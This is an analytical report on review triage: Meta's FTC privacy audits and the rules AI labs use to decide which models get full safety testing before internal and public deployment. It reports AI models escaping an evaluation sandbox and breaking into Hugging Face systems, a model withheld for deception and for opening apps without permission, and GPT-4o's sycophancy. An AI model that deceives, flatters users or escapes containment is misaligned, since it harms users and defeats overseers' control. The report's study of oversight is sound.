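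Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* suggests that Meta may simply have built a more orderly process that needed fewer people, rather than handing the work to AI. Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s, and the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI. Given what NPR had reported five months earlier, AI was probably part of the change, but the memo doesn't establish how much.

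The affected teams seem to include those responsible for Meta's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Meta paid $5 billion and accepted detailed rules for privacy review. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires the company to assess the privacy risks of every new or modified product before introducing it, and to record the safeguards and the decision. Releasing a product to a few users before its privacy review would therefore break the rules.

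The order also has two tiers. Every change needs a review, but only a change with a "material risk" to users' information needs a full written report. Examples include completely new products, products for minors and products that use health, financial or biometric data. These provisions neither require a human reviewer nor set a minimum number of reviewers, so automation alone does not appear to violate them.

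Automation still has to work. Meta must test the effectiveness of its privacy safeguards at least once a year. An independent assessor examines the program every two years and must explain what evidence it used, including any sampling and testing. It cannot rely primarily on statements from Meta's management. If Meta changes a safeguard during an assessment period, the assessor must evaluate the new version separately. The assessor also receives a quarterly list of all privacy decisions and could randomly sample the automated ones.

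This arrangement is stronger than an ordinary internal audit, but it covers only the protection of users' information. The assessor does not have to check whether the software missed a chatbot's bad medical advice. The assessments go to the FTC, which has published little of what it learned from them.

In 2023, the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to comply fully with the order, and said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. The law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* describes the public version of the allegations as heavily redacted and traces many of them to the assessor's first report. That report covered the program's first 180 days, years before the move to automated decisions, so it is not evidence against the software. If anything, it suggests that Meta's earlier, mostly human process had faults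 too.

The FTC wants to add restrictions to the order, and Meta disputes its power to do so. An appeals court allowed Meta's challenge to proceed in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In April 2026, the US government asked the trial court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the proceedings (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt*, 2026). The case is about who can change the settlement, so even a final ruling may not show whether automated review works.

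### How an audit could test a fast track

An auditor can test a fast track by drawing a random sample of approved launches and giving each one the full review it skipped. The company should define an error in advance, for example as a launch that belonged in the top tier. The expert reviewers should make their own decision before seeing the original one, because they might otherwise defer to it.

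Suppose they review 300 approvals and find no errors. If a fraction p of all approvals are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no wrong ones is about

(1 − p)ⁿ

A fast track with a 1% error rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing an audit of 300 cases with no errors found. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the true error rate after n checks without an error could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

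The invented firm from the queueing example had 2,600 launches a year. With its lenient form, it fast-tracked about 2,285 of them, and 13 of those were actually high-risk.

| Approvals sampled without finding an error | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong approvals per year at that rate | Chance of finding no errors if 13 approvals are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 69 | 56% |
| 300 | 1% | 23 | 16% |
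| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7 | less than 0.1% |

The rule slightly overstates the uncertainty when the sample is a large part of the total. For a sample of 300 approvals out of 2,285, the exact limit is about 21 wrong approvals, compared with 23 under the rule.

An error rate of 1% can still mean a high miss rate, because the firm has only 130 high-risk launches a year. If 23 of them took the fast track, the miss rate would be about 18%. An audit that found no errors in 300 approvals therefore could not rule out a form with almost twice the miss rate of the lenient one, which misses 10%.

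The audit also takes a lot of reviewer time. The firm can complete ten full reviews a week and already needs about six for new launches. If reviewers did audits only when no launch was waiting, 300 audits would take about 76 weeks, and the average launch would wait about half a working day longer. The strict form leaves reviewers almost no spare time, so the same 300 audits would take nearly 14 years.

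An auditor can also plant cases by writing descriptions of launches that are known to be high-risk and submitting them as if they came from product teams. This takes less reviewer time than a random sample, because reviewers don't have to examine thousands of harmless launches to find a few dangerous ones. If the system sends all 60 planted cases to full review, the rule of three puts its miss rate on similar cases below about 5%. But an auditor can only plant dangers that somebody has thought of, and would probably describe them more candidly than a team in a hurry. A random sample tests both the software and the descriptions that real teams submit.

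A company could also sample more heavily among launches that involve agents, health or minors. This should find more errors for the same effort, but the company shouldn't present the sample's error rate as the rate for the whole fast track. It would still need to check some other launches at random to find dangerous ones in categories it considered safe.

Audit reviewers can also make mistakes. If they catch only 80% of wrong approvals, a sample of 300 with no reported errors is only as good as a perfect check of 240. The highest plausible error rate rises to 1.25%, or about 29 wrong approvals a year at the invented firm.

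At Meta's scale, even a small error rate can mean many wrong approvals. If software approved 90% of the 21,600 privacy reviews Meta now does in a year, 300 checks without an error would still be compatible with about 194 wrong approvals. Lowering that figure to about 20 would take some 3,000 error-free checks. Protti's account gives no sample size, error rate or audit result, so readers can't do this calculation for Meta's system. They would need to know how many automated approvals the auditors examined, how they chose them, what they counted as an error and how many errors they found.

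## How AI labs decide which models get full testing

Besides the frontier models they release, AI labs produce many versions that the public never uses, such as snapshots saved during training, research models that nobody plans to sell, and trial updates to existing models. A full evaluation can take weeks, so labs have to choose which versions get one.

A lab first decides whether a new model or update is in scope, meaning that it needs a full evaluation. If it is, the lab uses the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. If the lab chooses weak safeguards, someone can still review the test results, which wouldn't exist if the lab had wrongly left the model out of scope.

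### Which models are in scope

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an earlier safeguards report already deals with the risks. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to an agent that only OpenAI's staff will use, if it is a substantial advance, and to a minor update that unexpectedly increases a model's abilities. A change in how OpenAI offers a model can also count, such as publishing the weights of a model it previously ran only on its own servers, because the earlier report may no longer apply.

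An update can rely on the earlier result unless its abilities have grown unexpectedly, which OpenAI can't know without running some tests. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets its legal duties, OpenAI starts with evaluations that take few enough resources to run widely. Some of them can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as attacks by human experts and resource-intensive outside evaluations. This resembles an intake questionnaire followed by full review, with the advantage that the lab tests the model instead of depending on its builders' description.

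An earlier test result can also go out of date. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better tools or prompts to use with it. A model that stayed just below a threshold in March could cross it in June without any change to its weights.

Anthropic used to test a model again after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) or after a fixed period of smaller improvements. In October 2024, it extended that period from three months to six. The shorter interval had forced its limited number of testers to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and left them less time to improve their methods. Anthropic also admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and said the extra time had led to better evaluations.

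The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has no such number. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also publish one for a model that only its staff use if the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research. That analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the risk is greater, but it may make that determination long after staff began using the model.

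These rules govern which models get a public risk analysis. Anthropic may test other models without publishing anything, so outsiders can learn little from the policy about how many models get a full evaluation.

The policy also doesn't define "significantly", and small updates can add up, as they can on a product fast track. If each version of a model uses 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, no single update reaches a fourfold increase, but the fourth has about five times (1.5⁴) the effective compute of the starting version. Anthropic's rule sensibly compares new models with every model the company has analyzed. But a system card, the document that labs publish with a new model, can count as an analysis, so a brief card for each small update could keep moving the point of comparison.

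In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk because it had already promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When a lab can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is safer to do the work required for models that have, although this takes up expert time that another model might need.

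Google DeepMind has also moved away from testing at fixed intervals. In 2024, the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. The September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment when Google first releases a new frontier model. A later version of that model needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Otherwise, it can rely on the first one. Google DeepMind's launch forum then has to act on these judgments.

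I think of the drawback of all these rules as one of checking.

An outsider who knew how much compute a lab had used could check whether it had followed a rule based on a fourfold increase in compute, but couldn't easily dispute the lab's judgment about whether an improvement was "material". However, compute is only a rough guide to danger, since a better training method can make a model much more capable without using more compute.

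California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, still uses a compute threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, so developers must decide for themselves which updates need a new report.

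### Which safeguards the results require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each area of risk it tracks. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

| Area | High | Critical |
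|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model removes obstacles to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
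| AI self-improvement | The model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | The model fully automates AI research, or speeds up progress to about five times the 2024 pace for several months |

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical tier for cyberattacks. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra that month, so a Critical rating does not prohibit release. It changes how strong the safeguards must be and how early they must be in place.

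OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate. The extra work is probably manageable for a handful of frontier models a year, but a company with thousands of product launches could not apply the same rule to all of them.

Anthropic's policy lists four thresholds. A model reaches one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and another if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. The other two concern AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and systems that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI.

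Anthropic has changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The previous version of its policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separated the measures Anthropic plans to take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry. For future models, it also replaced fixed lists of safeguards with a request for a strong argument that the risk is low.

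Anthropic argues that one lab's pause might make the world less safe if careless competitors kept going. It now commits to delaying its most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. It can still choose to pause at other times. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but any lab could use it to justify going ahead, and a lab is poorly placed to judge how careless its competitors are.

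Even a detailed threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain. Because gains multiply, a year at double speed would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

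In its July revision of the policy, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as met if AI tools were only keeping progress from slowing. A lab could therefore depend heavily on AI tools for research and still be below the threshold.

In November, Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the decision concerned the direction of the company's research. But they make it harder to tell which duties now apply. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report omits important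 information and covers a model that crosses this threshold. If no single model has crossed it, that requirement may not apply, although the policy also lists outside review among Anthropic's general plans for this level.

### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure, says the committee supposedly has the power to halt a release.

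At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and any resulting plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the bar for the "highly capable" label, which can trigger an independent review, is very high.

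At both companies, the people who make the decision are also responsible for the company's commercial success. The extra approvals help, but at Anthropic they depend partly on the executives' own account of their reasoning.

### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release) and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

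During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model to behave well. It trains the model in an isolated environment without internet access, monitors everything the model produces, and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of that environment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Before staff can use a new model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests how well it follows its developers' intentions and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of real coding work to see how the new model would have acted. The review matters because the model may then get access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and computer systems, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk.

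For a public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, including automated attacks on the model's safeguards, and reviews the alerts the model set off while staff were using it. Outside testers also evaluate its most capable models. Each review can therefore use evidence from the previous stage, which would not be possible with a single test just before release.

OpenAI tightened these requirements after an incident in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a rule requiring full testing only before public release would not have applied to it.

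The incident also shows the limits of a review before internal deployment. The models escaped while OpenAI was testing them, so containment has to work before anyone knows how dangerous a model is. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that a lab should not continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) without structured safety documentation. OpenAI describes full safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation, as a goal it has not yet reached.

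### The review that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model carries out without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

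Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for instructions, Ray reported. For example, such a model might open an app without the user's permission while completing a task.

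GPT-6 Astra's approval did not carry over to the new model, although the version number suggests a modest update. Capability thresholds alone might not have stopped the new model. GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so a somewhat more capable successor could have stayed in the same category and needed the same kinds of safeguards. The model failed because of its behavior, which OpenAI discovered because it also tested alignment. A lab that looked only for dangerous abilities when deciding whether an update needed full testing could have missed the problem.

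The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's review can stop a scheduled launch. It is weaker evidence that the review catches most unsafe models, since the public can't see how many doubtful ones passed. Canceling this release was also easier because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as after release, but refusing to release a model doesn't by itself stop employees from using it.

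### An outside check on Anthropic's judgment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes judgments about misaligned models that an outsider might want to check. For example, Anthropic holds that its models are unlikely to be good at causing harm secretly, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining danger.

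METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

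Reviewers also need to ask why a model's risk is low, because the reason affects how much of the argument they can reuse for the next model. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic accepts that the argument against sabotage may at first rely heavily on the limits of a model's abilities. When a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, every gain in capability weakens the case, so its successor needs a new assessment. Reviewers might reasonably reuse part of the argument for a somewhat more capable successor if the original model is safe because it was trained well and is watched closely.

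METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports giving outside reviewers confidential access, even though they can't then share everything they learn.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four groups that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The arrangements include secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Google also used Apollo Research to assess Gemini 3. Because the labs already depend on some of the same evaluators, models could end up waiting for outside review too.

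### A minimum testing period before internal deployment

METR had argued for earlier testing well before these incidents. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that employees could misuse an unreleased model, that the model itself could cause harm inside the company, and that someone could steal its weights. Testing just before public release comes too late to prevent any of these.

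AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release unless the lab also delays development and internal deployment. Otherwise, the lab's researchers can use the new model to build the next one while everyone outside is still working with the old one, which widens the gap between what the lab has and what the public can examine.

In November 2026, Anna Wang proposed a minimum testing period before internal deployment, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90 later. A fixed minimum protects testers from managers who want them to finish quickly. The studies of drug and patent reviews suggest that such pressure can lower the quality of decisions. A minimum is also easier to verify than a promise to test thoroughly, because an auditor needs to check only two dates.

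The cost depends on how quickly AI is improving. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example. With a delay of d days, the lab's newest model is ahead of the one its staff can use by a factor of

9^(d/365)

With a 10-day wait, the newest model has about 6% more effective compute than the one staff are using. With a 90-day wait, it has about 72% more. If progress were twice as fast, the newest model would have about 13% more after 10 days and almost three times as much after 90. The longer wait would therefore set staff back most when a lab's models were improving fastest, which is also when testing them might matter most.

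A longer testing period also puts more models in testing at once. By Little's law, a lab that finishes a new model every two weeks would have an average of 0.7 models in testing if the period were 10 days, and more than six if it were 90. Unless the lab hired more testers, each model might spend most of the 90 days waiting for attention. Anthropic's trouble with its three-month testing schedule suggests that this is a real danger. A minimum period delays each model without guaranteeing careful work, unless the lab also has to complete certain tests.

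Several details would determine whether the rule worked:

- **When the period starts.** Training often continues in stages, so a lab could start the clock with an early snapshot and then give staff a later, more capable one.
- **Which updates count.** If every update had to wait, a fix for a dangerous fault would be held up too. If small updates were exempt, the lab would again have to decide what counts as small.
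- **What counts as internal deployment.** Testers have to use the model in order to test it, and a trial with 500 employees could pass as a test.
- **What happens at the end.** A model that fails on day nine should not go into use on day 11 just because the time is up.

There are also reasons not to make the period too long. OpenAI learns how a model behaves in real work by deploying it internally, and uses that evidence when deciding whether to release it publicly. Longer testing in isolation would delay some of that learning. The Hugging Face break-in also happened during an evaluation, so a waiting period would not have prevented it.

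Ten days looks like a reasonable minimum testing period to start with. It would set a lab back little at the current pace of progress, and would show whether testers still find problems late in the period. If they regularly do, a longer minimum would be easier to justify. A lab that wanted to extend it to 90 days would first need enough testers to use the time.

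## Which launches get too little review

A launch is under-reviewed if it gets less scrutiny than its actual risk warrants. It can pass every check its tier requires and still be under-reviewed if the intake form put it in the wrong tier or the tier requires too little review.

People usually discover that a launch got too little review when it does harm, when a second review finds a problem that the first one missed, or when the company turns out to have broken its own rule. None of this evidence is conclusive. Harm doesn't prove that a review was too light, because careful reviewers miss things too. A second reviewer often knows more than the first one did, especially if customers have been using the product for months. A broken rule is the easiest to establish, sometimes by comparing two dates, but a company can break a rule on a harmless launch, and it can also rewrite the rule.

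### Small updates

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how the update passed review.

OpenAI's process had four main kinds of check. Automated tests measured the model's personality and its skill at tasks such as math and coding. Expert staff talked to it. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause, but also answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at how they rated and used it. OpenAI also tested potential frontier models for severe dangers, such as help with bioweapons, and had red teams attack them. In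 its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether it did either for this update.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results from the automated tests and the user trial and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

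The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal (a score that guides reinforcement learning) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so OpenAI thinks the new signal helped to weaken the existing signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it also relied on what users liked, and so counted flattery as a success.

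OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the rollout. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. This quick recovery supports the argument for light review and close monitoring of online products. But people were already using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and restoring the old model could not undo a decision someone had made over the weekend.

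OpenAI then changed its process so that behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks and planned an extra trial phase with volunteers for some updates. By the later *GPT-5.1* update, the standard safety review included tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who may be experiencing delusions or mania, according to that update's system card addendum.

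Whether the GPT-4o update had too little review depends on what counts as review. It went through several checks, and more hours of the same checks might not have helped. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and no rule for what to do when experts had doubts they couldn't measure. It expected the update to be "fairly subtle", which helps explain why the company didn't announce it in advance.

OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, that would abolish the low tier and soon leave reviewers with a backlog. It would take less review time to run a short set of behavior tests on every update and move an update to a higher tier whenever an expert tester has doubts about it. OpenAI could have moved its update to a higher tier because of testers' doubts, without knowing in advance that sycophancy would be the problem.

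### Models that a company doesn't consider frontier

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 eleven days before it finished rolling out the GPT-4o update, and published no system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model", according to an excerpt on the news site AllSides (2025).

OpenAI's reasoning was that its o3 and o4-mini models did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But it also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Kahn and Nolan (2025) point out in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks below its threshold for withholding a model. Without a report on GPT-4.1, the public couldn't tell whether the new model had crossed that threshold.

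Both comparisons are reasonable, but for different purposes. If a stronger model is already available with adequate safeguards, a weaker one probably adds little to the danger of, say, a bioweapon. This argument was slightly premature for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI didn't release o3 and o4-mini, with their safety report, until two days later. A business replacing GPT-4o in its customer service chatbot mainly needs to know how the new model differs from the old one, whatever the strongest model can do.

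SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, tried to answer the second question. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* describes how SplxAI's researchers built a financial adviser chatbot with 11 security rules they had already used with GPT-4o. In more than 1,000 simulated conversations, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse.

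This second review was rather harsh because the researchers had written the instructions for the older model. They got better results when they rewrote them from scratch using OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1, but it took them four to five hours to write instructions that worked. Many businesses would probably reuse their old ones. The test is therefore good evidence that the upgrade could weaken a customer's safeguards, but much weaker evidence that the model itself was dangerous.

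OpenAI responded to CyberScoop by citing the scope rule in its Preparedness Framework, which it had revised the same week it launched GPT-4.1. It also cited a 2023 post about reserving safety testing resources for models more powerful than any in the industry. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing. He would rather OpenAI drop a commitment than keep it and not follow it, but he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off.

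When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025, it also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal test results more often, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 out of 1 for resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), but only 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini.

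Those scores measure how well the model resists misuse, not whether it has abilities that would make misuse catastrophic, so they don't show whether OpenAI was right to treat GPT-4.1 as outside the frontier. They suggest, though, that "not frontier" is a poor reason to skip a public report, because customers needed to know about the weak score even if the model was nowhere near a capability threshold.

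### Previews and experimental releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. It came without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Google's head of product for Gemini said this was because the release was experimental, according to a timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

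In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), Google did say that it had run internal development evaluations and "assurance evaluations" before releasing the model. But Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* argued at the time that without seeing a model card, outsiders couldn't know whether Google had done any safety evaluations.

A six-page card followed on April 16, three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US think tank, called it "meager" and suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have decided to hold back the results until the model was available to all users. Only the first explanation would mean that the model got too little review. Holding back results makes too little review harder to detect, but it doesn't make the model more dangerous.

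According to a forum summary, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, only after the release. In 2024, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how governments take part, if at all.

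PauseAI argues that Google broke its promise about governments outright and its promise about outside testing in spirit. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers made a similar accusation in an open letter. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models go through rigorous checks, including by the institute and other outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The phrase "as appropriate" gives Google a lot of discretion over outside testing before launch. Google's failure to say whether a government had tested the model, even when reporters asked, is harder to defend.

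The lawmakers also asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. This is sensible because Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to everyone from the first day, and calling it experimental didn't reduce anyone's exposure.

Google published a longer report in late June and gave the UK institute early access to a later model, Gemini 3. But in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report only once per model family. Bankston worried that versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity might not get published results of their own, although fine-tuning can change a model's behavior considerably. OpenAI had also been late, publishing its card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after releasing the product.

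### Flagship models with a launch date

Top-tier launches can also get too little review if the company sets the date before it knows how long testing will take. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called this "reckless".

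The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI responded that its safety practices were still rigorous and that describing them as reduced was unfair.

A shorter test can be as good as a longer one, since software can now run many tests that people once did by hand, and a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor may need less testing. But the newspaper's sources also said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, which suggests that it hadn't just become more efficient. Research on drug approvals near deadlines gives some further reason for concern, although other researchers dispute the main finding. The tester's complaint is still an opinion about the process and doesn't establish that OpenAI missed a particular danger.

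Later outside tests of OpenAI's models were also short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists their lengths from published reports. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in summer 2025 and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The groups did different work, so the figures don't establish a trend. They also leave out OpenAI's own tests and those of Microsoft, which is hardly independent because it is OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5 with more than 70 experts.

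METR received a first version of GPT-5 on July 10 and delivered preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. If the results had been bad, OpenAI would have had to fix the model, test it again and decide whether to release it within six days, or postpone a major launch. A company could leave more time by agreeing on a date for the test results and announcing the launch only after it has them.

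A launch date doesn't always take priority. In September 2026, OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Two months earlier, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had ranked OpenAI first among the AI companies for risk assessment, partly because of its broader set of evaluations. The institute campaigns for stronger AI safety measures and has little reason to flatter the company. The complaints of April 2025 may therefore be at least partly out of date, though neither the decision nor the ranking shows how many days OpenAI's own testers now get.

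### Models in use inside the lab

Under-review before internal deployment is particularly hard to see because customers can't complain about a model they have never used. Labs first deploy their most advanced models internally for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). For example, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

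Delaney and colleagues describe safety testing as one purpose of the internal-use phase, so six weeks of internal use isn't by itself a sign of under-review. The risk depends on what else staff do with the model. Letting it edit the company's code needs prior review much more than testing it in an isolated environment does.

Labs have differed on whether to finish external safety testing before many staff use a model. In a company survey published as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), one company said its external safety tests came before broad internal deployment, and another said they came after. A third said its external tests for scheming, cyberattacks and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) came first. These answers are self-reported. If outsiders found a problem at the company that tested afterwards, many employees would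 already have been using the model.

The Hugging Face break-in fits this category only loosely, because it happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's staff ran the tests but relied too much on the isolated environment around the models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI has since concluded that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models, and now monitors all internal use that involves tools. As with GPT-4o, the company had underestimated a risk when it wrote its rules, and addressed it later.

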